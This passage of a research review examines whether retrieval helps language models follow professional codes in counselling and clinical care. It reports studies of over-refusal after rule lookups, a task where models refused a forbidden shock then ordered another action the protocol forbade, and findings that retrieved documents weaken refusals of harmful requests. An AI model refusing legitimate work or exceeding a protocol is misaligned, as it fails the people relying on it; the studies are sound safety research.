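The open-weight models most often broke rules on consent, service arrangements and crisis management. They did better on confidentiality and professional boundaries. Wang and colleagues suggest that procedures and duties that depend on context are harder for models to follow than explicit limits. This is mildly encouraging for retrieval, because handbooks usually set out procedures step by step.

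However, the benchmark did not test retrieval. The judge received the principle at stake in each scenario, while the model under test saw only its system instruction and the conversation. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) also uses a code for marking, scoring models' ethical reasoning on the five general principles of the APA's code. Like CPGBench, these benchmarks measure only b₀, the rate without documents.

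### A guidebook and a reminder

The simplest intervention is to give the model a professional textbook. Peng and Nie (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models*, tested ERNIE-3.5, an older Chinese model, on 1,096 questions from the national examination for counsellors. They report that its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 59.6% when they gave it the official-level guidebook as a reference.

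The paper's own breakdown gives a different result. With the guidebook, ERNIE correctly answered 124 questions about basic knowledge, 311 that required analysis of a case, and 298 that required applying knowledge to one, for a total of 733, or 66.9%. The discrepancy matters because the examination's pass mark is 60. The guidebook clearly helped by either count, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

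According to the breakdown, the gain was about the same for applied questions (20 percentage points) as for basic ones (21). But the applied questions are also multiple choice, asking, for instance, which diagnosis is most likely or which technique the counsellor in a transcript used. A model that can recognise a technique in a transcript may not use it when counselling someone itself.

An experiment on motivational interviewing shows how wide this gap can be. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking. Its founders said in 2016 that using it to sell products is unethical. Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, asked five models to use it for selling. Each model received 30 requests, half for harmful products such as cigarettes and half for ordinary ones such as books and diamonds.

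GPT-4o answered 95% of a test on motivational interviewing correctly, but it and the other four models helped with all 15 requests to use the method to sell ordinary products. The models refused most requests to sell harmful products such as cigarettes, which suggests that they refused because of the product and not because a counselling method was being misused.

Kong and Moon then added an instruction to reflect on the purpose of motivational interviewing and on its ethical use before answering. They did not supply the founders' statement or any code. The number of ethical replies rose substantially:

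| Requests to sell | Ethical replies without the reminder | Ethical replies with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | 0 of 75 | 33 of 75 |
| Harmful products | 62 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

GPT-4o's ethical replies rose from 14 of 30 to 25. The models must have drawn on what they had already learned in training, so part of the problem was that the original request did not prompt them to apply the rule. For a widely published rule, a developer may therefore get much of the benefit from two lines of instruction, without search. This will not work for a rule found only in one helpline's handbook. It also failed for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which still helped to sell every ordinary product. That model may not have known the rule or may have failed to apply it, and supplying the text would help to show which.

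Every request in the test was improper, so a model that refused everything would have achieved a perfect score. The reminder seems to have made some models more suspicious without making them more discerning. When Kong and Moon asked GPT-4 to classify replies, it misclassified 15 of the 62 ethical ones as unethical without the reminder and 43 with it. The reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43% to 81% without this side effect.

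These studies show that models break professional rules, that a guidebook can improve exam answers and that a reminder can improve conduct. None of them compared the number of violations with and without a retrieved code of ethics, so they do not show whether retrieving one improves conduct.

The materials for such an experiment already exist. Shen and colleagues had models write questions, each based on one known principle. A researcher could test a model on each question with no document, with passages retrieved from the five Australian documents, and with the relevant principle in the prompt, as in the oracle condition of the oral cancer experiment. Repeating the comparison under the pressure that Wang and colleagues applied would show whether any benefit lasts beyond the first reply.

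### Describing a technique and using it

Treatment manuals are harder to follow than prohibitions because they require a choice of technique at every turn. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, studied three techniques:

- validation and reflection, which acknowledges the client's feelings without challenging the thought behind them
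- Socratic questioning, which helps the client to examine that thought
- alternative perspectives, which helps the client to see the situation differently

The researchers first gave four models 220 examination questions on CBT. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored highest, with 96%, and the others scored between 75% and 90%. In a preliminary study of conversations, expert reviewers found that DeepSeek used validation in 67% of cases and Socratic questioning in 7%. It also received the lowest rating for how well it carried out its techniques, although only the gap between it and the top-rated model was statistically significant. The researchers left it out of the main experiment, so the often-quoted 96% does not apply to any model tested there.

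The main experiment used Mistral-7B, Gemma3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B in 14 simulated cases of ten turns each. Sinha and colleagues report that supplying definitions of the techniques, with a single line of reasoning before the reply, did not change the models' behaviour. They had more success with a longer procedure, in which a separate model first broke the client's message down into triggers, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours. The program also retrieved related terms from a standard clinical vocabulary and checked whether the message supported them. The model then wrote one candidate reply for each of the three techniques, scored them and sent the best.

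To measure the effect of this procedure, the researchers invented an index:

F = w × Δ² / (d + ε)

All its distances are between embedding vectors. Δ is the difference between the guided and unguided replies' distances from the client's message, d is the distance between the guided reply and the model's usual replies, w is the weight of the chosen technique, and ε corrects for sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. The average for the three models was between 1.18% and 1.34%.

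F squares Δ, so it can be small even when a reply changes a good deal, and a value of about 1% does not mean that 1% of replies changed. With w at 1, a difference of 0.1 and a denominator of 0.6 give 0.01/0.6, or 1.7%. In one case, a client said that he made no errors at work and asked how he could be wrong about his colleagues. Gemma's unguided reply told him that talented people can have blind spots, while its guided reply asked whether he could remember any feedback that had suggested room for improvement. A supervisor would consider that a real change of technique, but F was only 1.6%. Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so a reply that moves away from the client's words counts as much as one that moves towards them.

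The models' choices of technique are easier to interpret. The table shows them alongside the share of ratings in which human reviewers were confident they saw each technique. A reply can contain more than one technique, so the reviewers' figures may not add up to 100%.

| Model | Technique the model chose: validation, questioning, alternative | Technique reviewers saw: validation, questioning, alternative |
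|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64%, 26%, 10% | 78%, 11%, 27% |
| Gemma3-12B | 21%, 78%, 1% | 64%, 53%, 8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82%, 18%, 0% | 46%, 61%, 35% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all three models remained biased towards validation, but Gemma selected Socratic questioning in 109 of 140 turns. The reviewers still saw validation more often than questioning in Gemma's replies, while in GPT-OSS's replies they saw more questioning than its selections implied. These comparisons are rough because the reviewers often disagreed with each other and rated only one ten-turn conversation per model, whereas the selections cover all 14 conversations. Still, a developer who checks adherence to a manual by counting which techniques a model selected could get a misleading picture of what it wrote.

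The reviewers also disagreed on which reply was best. Their agreement on whether to keep the model's choice was barely above chance (0.02 to 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a problem for any test of a treatment manual, because several techniques can be reasonable at the same point in a session, whereas a guideline may give one right dose. The clinicians who reviewed CARE-RAG's questions found similar grey areas in the manual for exposure therapy.

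Another way to get a model to use a technique is to leave the decision to a controller. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) describes one that decides when to intervene separately from what to ask, and uses templates to guide the questions. The paper reports more accurate guidance and more purposeful questions than ordinary models produced. One senior counsellor and eight graduate students assessed simulated dialogues, so the result still needs testing with real clients. It is nonetheless consistent with the CBT experiment's finding that a model is more likely to change its behaviour when a program makes it work through the choices than when it is only given definitions.

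### Retrieval in a system with many parts

Counselling systems that use retrieval often combine it with other methods, which makes its contribution hard to identify. For example, Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) built coTherapist, an assistant for therapists, on a model with only one billion weights. They trained the model further on psychotherapy texts, therapists' turns in counselling dialogues and synthetic instructions. They then connected it to a library of textbooks, treatment manuals, lectures and guidelines, from which it retrieves three passages per question. The full system also plans its search, then drafts, criticises and revises its answer before replying.

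Five licensed psychologists and 15 clinical psychology students compared the full system with a version that had the training and retrieval but not the planning and self-criticism. They rated the full system 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy and the simpler version 2.1. For safety and trustworthiness, the ratings were 3.8 and 2.6.

Both versions used retrieval, so the improvement came from the additional steps. The simpler version's low scores show that a small model with access to authoritative manuals can still give answers that experts consider poor. The self-criticism step checked for signs of crisis and for faithfulness to the therapeutic approach. A helpline could similarly check every draft against its own rules, although a model with one billion weights might not do this reliably.

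Adhikary and colleagues also tested an untrained version of the base model. A language model graded therapist-like behaviour from 0 to 4, giving the untrained version 1.6, the version with training and retrieval 2.5, the full system 3.2 and human answers 3.5. The manuals may have contributed to the rise from 1.6 to 2.5, but the researchers changed the training at the same time. All the tests used written questions, so they provide little evidence of how the system would behave in a long conversation. The researchers recommend against using it directly with clients.

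### Choosing when to retrieve

Oh, Kim and Choi (2026) isolated the effect of retrieval in *When Retrieval Helps*. They trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, on counselling conversations, then kept it fixed while varying only its use of documents. The collection held 40 documents with advice on coping, explanations of conditions such as depression, and safety guidance. The search used BM25 keyword scoring and returned three passages.

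| Use of documents | Overall quality | Empathy | Specificity | Share of replies flagged for medical advice | Share of questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.15 | 4.81 | 3.92 | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 4.12 | 4.78 | 3.97 | 1% | 100% |
| Selective | 4.17 | 4.83 | 3.96 | 0% | 9% |

Always retrieving documents made the answers slightly more specific and slightly worse overall, but these differences are too small to mean much by themselves. Before the counselling training, the model scored 4.39 overall, so the training lowered quality eight times as much as retrieval did. However, the training reduced medical advice, which the grader had flagged in 4% of the original model's replies.

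The risk of retrieval was clearer on a second set of questions, which tried to provoke bad conduct. Always retrieving increased the overall failure rate, mainly because the model more often strayed into therapy or made assumptions about the person. One would expect this if passages about coping techniques prompt the model to prescribe them. On a helpline that forbids counselling, documents written for therapists could therefore make the model overstep more often, even when every statement in them is correct.

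Oh and colleagues avoided the increase by retrieving selectively. Their program first applies fixed rules to detect signs of danger, such as talk of suicide, abuse or unsafe use of medicines. If it finds any, it retrieves from the safety documents. Otherwise, the model drafts an answer without documents and scores, from 1 to 5, how much the question calls for explanation, how much it calls for coping advice, and how generic the draft is. The program retrieves documents if the explanation or coping score reaches 4, or if the three scores average at least 3.25. If not, it sends the draft.

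Selective retrieval had the same overall failure rate on the provocative questions as no retrieval. This is largely to be expected, because the program used documents for only 7.5% of those questions and otherwise sent the draft that the model would have sent anyway. The usefulness scores had little influence at the thresholds the researchers chose, and the fixed rules for danger triggered most of the retrieval. A developer might get nearly the same result from those rules alone.

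This kind of gate could fail the helpline's texter. She doesn't mention suicide, so fixed rules for danger could easily miss her. Suppose the model then scores her message 3 for explanation and 4 for coping advice, and its own draft 2 for being generic. The average is only 3, but the coping score is high enough to trigger a search of the coping documents, which include one on sleep hygiene. The program wouldn't search the safety documents, because it does that only when its rules have detected danger. A helpline that used this gate would have to keep its universal rules outside the gate.

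### One message, a rule and an example

The program could retrieve model answers instead of rules. The helpline would store past messages with replies that its supervisors consider good. When a new message arrived, the program would find the most similar stored messages and put them in the prompt with their replies. These examples would make the language model more likely to write a similar reply, even if the prompt didn't explain why the stored replies were good.

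A model given a rule has to work out what the rule requires in the case at hand. If the prompt contains the helpline's instruction to ask every caller directly about suicide, the model must recognise that a texter counts as a caller, that a question about "dark thoughts" may not be direct enough, and that it need not ask again if she has already answered. A strong model will usually manage this. But the rule doesn't guide tone, and a draft that goes straight from the texter's account of a sleepless week to a question about suicide could comply with the handbook and still sound like a form.

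Suppose the collection contains an exchange with a student who had also slept badly and felt that everything was pointless. The volunteer acknowledged how exhausting that must be, then asked gently and plainly whether the student was thinking about suicide. A model that imitated this reply would probably write a better draft than one given only the rule.

The example also has an advantage in the search, because the texter's message resembles the student's message much more closely than it resembles the rule. Some illustrative numbers show how much this could matter. In the earlier calculation, a rule that the search found 40% of the time and the model followed 95% of the time gave an on-guideline rate of 0.74. Suppose the search found a suitable example 80% of the time and the model copied the essential question from it only 85% of the time. If 60% of the other drafts were acceptable, as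 before, the rate would be

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.80

The example would then do better than the rule, even though the model follows it less reliably.

This depends on what is in the collection. The closest match might instead be an exchange with a shift worker who slept badly and had no other troubles, taken from after the volunteer had already asked about suicide. The reply would contain good advice about blackout curtains but no question about suicide, and it would not show that the volunteer had asked earlier. The rule does not have this weakness because it applies to every conversation, including those that resemble no previous case.

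Retrieved rules and retrieved examples also fail differently as the conversation continues. If the texter answers that she has thought about suicide, the example of the student helps only if the stored exchange went the same way. The handbook will have a procedure for this answer, and a search should now find it because the conversation contains the word "suicide". This helpline would probably do best to keep the universal rule in the fixed instruction, retrieve procedures when they become relevant, and use examples to show how volunteers ask difficult questions. This conclusion is based on how the methods work, since none of the counselling studies compared retrieved rules with retrieved examples.

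Imitation also creates a problem specific to machines. One psychologist in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues said they might tell a patient who couldn't sleep that they had had sleepless nights too. This can be kind and truthful when a person says it, but the mental health practitioners in the study considered any such self-disclosure by a model deceptive. A chatbot that learns from good replies in a training manual for volunteers could therefore learn to break the code of ethics.

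Training on human conversations seems to have caused a similar error. SQPsychLLM-8B, the model with the lowest share of ethical replies in PsychEthicsBench, was also among the worst for claiming false credentials. Shen and colleagues think this is probably because its developers trained it only on dialogues between therapists and clients, without teaching it to identify itself as an AI system.

Retrieved examples should have a weaker effect than training, but they carry the same risk, and so do ordinary reference works. When Adhikary and colleagues gave their model textbook passages without training it in tone, its answers became accurate but dry, like the textbooks. The researchers had supplied the passages for their content, but the model also picked up their style. A model given a handbook written in policy language may likewise produce drafts that follow the policy but read like a policy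 document.

A service could reduce these problems by editing its examples to suit the speaker who will use them. For a chatbot, it would have to remove self-disclosure and claims of professional experience. For drafts that a volunteer reviews and sends, a line about sleepless nights could stay, provided the volunteer deletes it when it isn't true. The service would also need to protect the people whose conversations it stores. Iftikhar and colleagues used transcripts that both the client and the counsellor had agreed to make public in anonymised form. A helpline that promises confidentiality cannot simply copy past messages into a database, because a model that closely imitates an example may repeat a detail that identifies the person who wrote it.

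## What retrieved documents do to refusals

The helpline in the earlier example forbids advice on medicine doses. When a texter asks whether he can take a second sleeping tablet, a model drafting the reply should decline and refer him to a doctor or pharmacist. But the handbook may have a background chapter on medicines, and a search on his message would probably find it. Several research groups have tested whether relevant documents make a model more likely to answer questions it should decline.

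### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those. A safety classifier labelled the answers safe or unsafe, and it agreed with another classifier 85% of the time.

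Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2% and GPT-4o's from 3.6% to about 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 1%. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs included a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers with each kind of set.

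| Model | No documents | Harmless paragraphs | At least one harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmless paragraphs accompanied 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, mostly because harmful paragraphs, though much more dangerous, were rare. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is better evidence that harmless text can weaken a refusal. Even a single document could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

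An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when the retrieved documents were harmless, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, for example by turning a page on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. Sometimes it added harmful material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses requests without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources, but they did not test this explanation directly.

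The 16 risk categories used by An and colleagues include three that concern professional limits: unauthorised legal practice, unauthorised medical advice and tailored financial advice. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven categories without documents, with law and finance among its weakest, and in all 16 with documents. Its rate of unsafe answers rose in every category. A model that answers questions in the three professional categories exceeds its role, but these prompts contained no handbook to define that role. An and colleagues point out that answering a legal question might be acceptable in a system built on a collection of statutes.

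### The answer, the topic or just more text

Wikipedia paragraphs could have weakened refusals by supplying the answer, by bringing up the topic or simply by making the prompt longer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these possibilities by choosing the documents themselves. They gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random articles on harmless subjects.

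The table gives the share of replies that conveyed the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

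Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was harmful. They flagged fewer replies and often disagreed with each other, but the pattern was similar. Every model was most harmful when the answer was present, and replies were safest overall with random articles. Compared with no documents, related articles left Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as harmful or less harmful, but made Phi slightly more harmful and Qwen clearly more harmful. In one reply, Qwen wrote that the articles lacked the information and then supplied it from its own knowledge, a pattern An and colleagues had described.

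The evidence therefore still supports the broad claim that retrieval can make a model less safe, and a model that passes a safety test without documents may still fail with them. Harmless documents have this effect only on some models. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia and found that their average refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests fell from 90% to 71%, and that safety instructions raised it only to 79%. They concluded that the decline was largely independent of what the model retrieved. This stronger claim is poorly supported, because if it were generally true, random articles should also have made models less safe.

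The choice of questions may explain part of the difference from An and colleagues' results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts and left out requests to write harmful content, such as the speech on climate change, for which a model can most easily repurpose a harmless page. They also left out legal, medical and other specialised advice, because it is poorly defined and depends heavily on context. Their benchmark therefore has no question like the one about the sleeping tablet. They tested no commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

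### Unwilling or uninformed

A model may refuse a request because it recognises the request as harmful or because it cannot find the answer in its documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these two kinds of refusal separately. Refusals for missing information generally became more common with related articles, and more common still with random ones. Part of the apparent safety in those conditions therefore came from the instruction to use only the documents.

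The two kinds of refusal can read differently. When asked about a way to cause fatal accidents, Phi without documents replied that discussing this was inappropriate and suggested contacting the authorities or a support organisation. When given random articles, it replied that its documents were about gardening and did not cover the subject. Both replies withheld the information, but only the first told the user that the request was dangerous and where to find help. A distressed texter needs that help, so a reply saying only that the handbook does not cover the subject would serve them poorly.

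A refusal caused by missing information can also end when the information is added. If the helpline's handbook contains no doses, the model may decline the question about the tablet for that reason alone, and it may start to answer once somebody adds a set of package leaflets. A developer should therefore test refusals with the forbidden answer in the prompt. This matters especially for crisis services, because Ministral and Qwen became more willing to give harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when the article contained them. A volunteer may need details from a handbook to judge how much danger a caller is in, but the same details could be harmful in a reply.

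A model can also appear safe because it reads documents poorly. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by documents in An and colleagues' main experiment, but it also declined to answer 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs supplied.

### Pages that warn against the request

A handbook's passages on overdose or self-harm are mostly warnings, and *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that relevant warnings could weaken a model's refusal. The researchers gave eight open-weight models harmful requests together with web pages that ranged from opposing the behaviour to enabling it. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance.

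The average was 1.80 without a page and 2.25 with a relevant page that opposed the behaviour. Pages on unrelated subjects did not raise it. The harmful details in the replies were often absent from the page. Hiding the topic-specific words restored refusals, even though the page still opposed the behaviour. The researchers concluded that a relevant page prompts the model to use what it already knows about the subject.

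This agrees with the results from *RAG-Safety-Bench* on two models both studies tested. Opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but barely changed Gemma-3-12B's, which went from 2.02 to 1.97. The effect was also much smaller in most of the commercial models Nawal and colleagues tried. It was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

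The score also depended on how the page reached the model. Across all the relevant pages, it averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page as part of answering the request, 2.47 when a program pasted it into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched it in an earlier turn. A model that has begun to act on a request may be less likely to refuse it afterwards. Separating the search from the request lowered the score a little, but all three averages were well above the 1.80 without a page.

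### Documents that say when to refuse

Unlike a handbook or code of ethics, these pages contained no rules about what the model was allowed to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They wrote a document with 107 safety rules in 21 categories and gave three Qwen3 models the option of looking up rules in it. For comparison, they also tested the models with no rules and with a one-sentence reminder not to answer questions that violate regulations.

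| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests: no rules, reminder, lookup | Refusals of harmless requests: no rules, reminder, lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66%, 78%, 93% | 6%, 13%, 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69%, 84%, 97% | 5%, 13%, 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74%, 89%, 98% | 6%, 14%, 28% |

Relevant documents can therefore strengthen refusals if they contain rules about refusing. But the models also refused many more harmless requests. On the hardest set of these, which only sounded dangerous, Qwen3-14B refused 16% without rules and 81% with the lookup. When a program put retrieved rules in the prompt by default, the models tended to match requests to prohibitions that did not apply. A helpline's rule against dose advice could similarly lead a model to refuse to discuss sleep at all.

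The reminder achieved about half of the improvement in safety with about 40% of the extra refusals, so looking up the rules improved safety further but added slightly more refusals relative to the gain. The researchers then trained the models to decide when to consult the rules and how to apply them. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 4–6%, and at least 98% of replies to harmful requests were safe. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, but a developer who only attaches a rulebook should expect it. The study used general safety rules and fairly small models, so the percentages may not carry over to a profession's code.

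Stored examples may also help a model learn when to decline. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied requests to misuse software tools and found that retrieving examples of preferred and unwanted replies raised refusal rates for every model. On average, the models refused 2.8 times as often as with ordinary retrieval. This is encouraging for a helpline that stores sample answers, although the helpline would also need examples of when to help.

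Alarming text in the documents can cause needless refusals even without any rule. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked models legitimate questions and mixed harmful passages into most of the document sets. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, most often those about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. The older Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, so a vetted handbook should cause fewer refusals. A chapter on suicide methods or drug overdoses might still trigger them in a sensitive model.

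### An organisation's own rules

General safety training cannot teach a model everything a particular employer prohibits. *Compass* (2026) tested whether seven models followed organisations' own lists of what a chatbot may and may not do, in eight industries including healthcare and finance. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of the forbidden requests that the researchers had designed to be difficult. Ordinary users would probably cause fewer failures, but many of a helpline's rules are specific to the organisation. For example, a maximum dose is not dangerous information in general, so safety training does little to make a model withhold one.

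Newer models resist plainly unsafe requests much better. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark from November, found that frontier models passed at least 93% of its tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. Another task, which did not test retrieval, involved a resuscitation team with its own protocol. A surgeon asked the model to shock a patient who still had a guide wire in a vein. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all refused, but in 89% of runs they then ordered the team to remove the wire so that they could give the shock, which the protocol also forbade.

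None of these experiments had a current frontier model search a professional handbook for limits on what it should do. The resuscitation task suggests that such a test should also check what the model says after it refuses. A model could decline to give the texter a dose for his sleeping tablet and then, trying to be helpful, give him one for a herbal remedy.

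## Trials with practitioners and patients

In a clinic or a law office, a professional usually reads a model's advice before acting on it, and may ignore it. Trials with practitioners therefore measure the combined result of the advice and the reader's response. Most of them compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they measure the effect of the whole tool and can't isolate the effect of its guidelines.

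### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a tool called AI Consult in 15 of these clinics, over nearly 40,000 visits.

When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of relevant clinical guidelines, details of Penda's setting and examples of suitable alerts. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow rings a bell and the clinician may open the alert, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

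The summary is always in the prompt, so the tool doesn't need to search, but the summary has to be complete. In a survey, one clinician asked for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies after running into problems with all three.

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. After a month of familiarisation, the main comparison ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits across both periods without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

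The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. Dividing 1 by the number of visits per error avoided gives the absolute reduction, and dividing that by the relative reduction gives the error rate without the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided | Implied error rate, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 28%, 19% |
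| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 35%, 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 35%, 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 57%, 49% |

Physicians still found a treatment error in about half of all visits with the tool. When two physicians rated the same visit, however, their agreement on whether there was an error was only fair (0.22 to 0.29 out of 1). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect, so it is unlikely to have created these reductions.

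A bigger concern is that the physicians judged written notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians couldn't tell a clinician who never asked a question from one who asked it and didn't write down the answer. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping.

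The study did not detect a benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Follow-up measures can also make bad care look good. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

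OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to heed the warnings

Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version ran automatically, but that alone didn't solve the problem. At the start of the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group that could not.

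Korom and colleagues found several practical causes. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so alerts arrived too late. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. If an alert appeared only as the patient was leaving the room, the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history that Penda's clinicians did not routinely collect.

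Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, adjusted the thresholds and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

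The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% in the main period. Penda was still adjusting the prompt in the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the underlying model stayed the same throughout, and the tool did little until clinicians began to act on its alerts.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the AI. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. If clinicians learn a guideline from repeated alerts, a trial that switched the guideline off halfway through would underestimate its effect.

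Two deaths during the study illustrate why it matters that clinicians see the alerts. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician who had no access to the tool, while AI Consult recorded several red alerts without displaying them. The other, an infant with low oxygen, saw a clinician in the AI group during the first month, when red alerts did not display reliably. The tool had recommended oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the alert.

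### A second trial, with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an almost identical tool at all 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the clinician was in.

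Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

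Reviewers of 2,000 records again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But the trial found no clear improvement in several tasks for which guidelines give fairly definite rules. Clinicians with the tool correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics in 42% of fever cases, compared with 46% for those without it. The trial also detected no difference in incorrect malaria prescriptions, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved very few patients, so they don't rule out an effect.

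The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28.4%. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to follow the tool, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would get than those from Penda's first rollout, which included weekly coaching.

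Two weeks may also be too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the tool with making sure she did not miss it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which may require surgery. If the defect had been missed, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later.

Both Penda studies compare the whole tool with no tool, so neither shows how much the guideline summary contributed. Penda's clinicians also already had unusually good support. In 2019 and 2020, the company put simple decision trees for common conditions into its records system. Adherence to the national guidelines covered by the trees rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality programmes. That may have left the language model less to correct.

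### Severe errors and omissions in NOHARM

Researchers running a clinical trial can rarely tell whether a tool left something out, because nobody has listed everything each patient needed. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, made such a list for 100 cases. They based the cases on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its 2026 revision.

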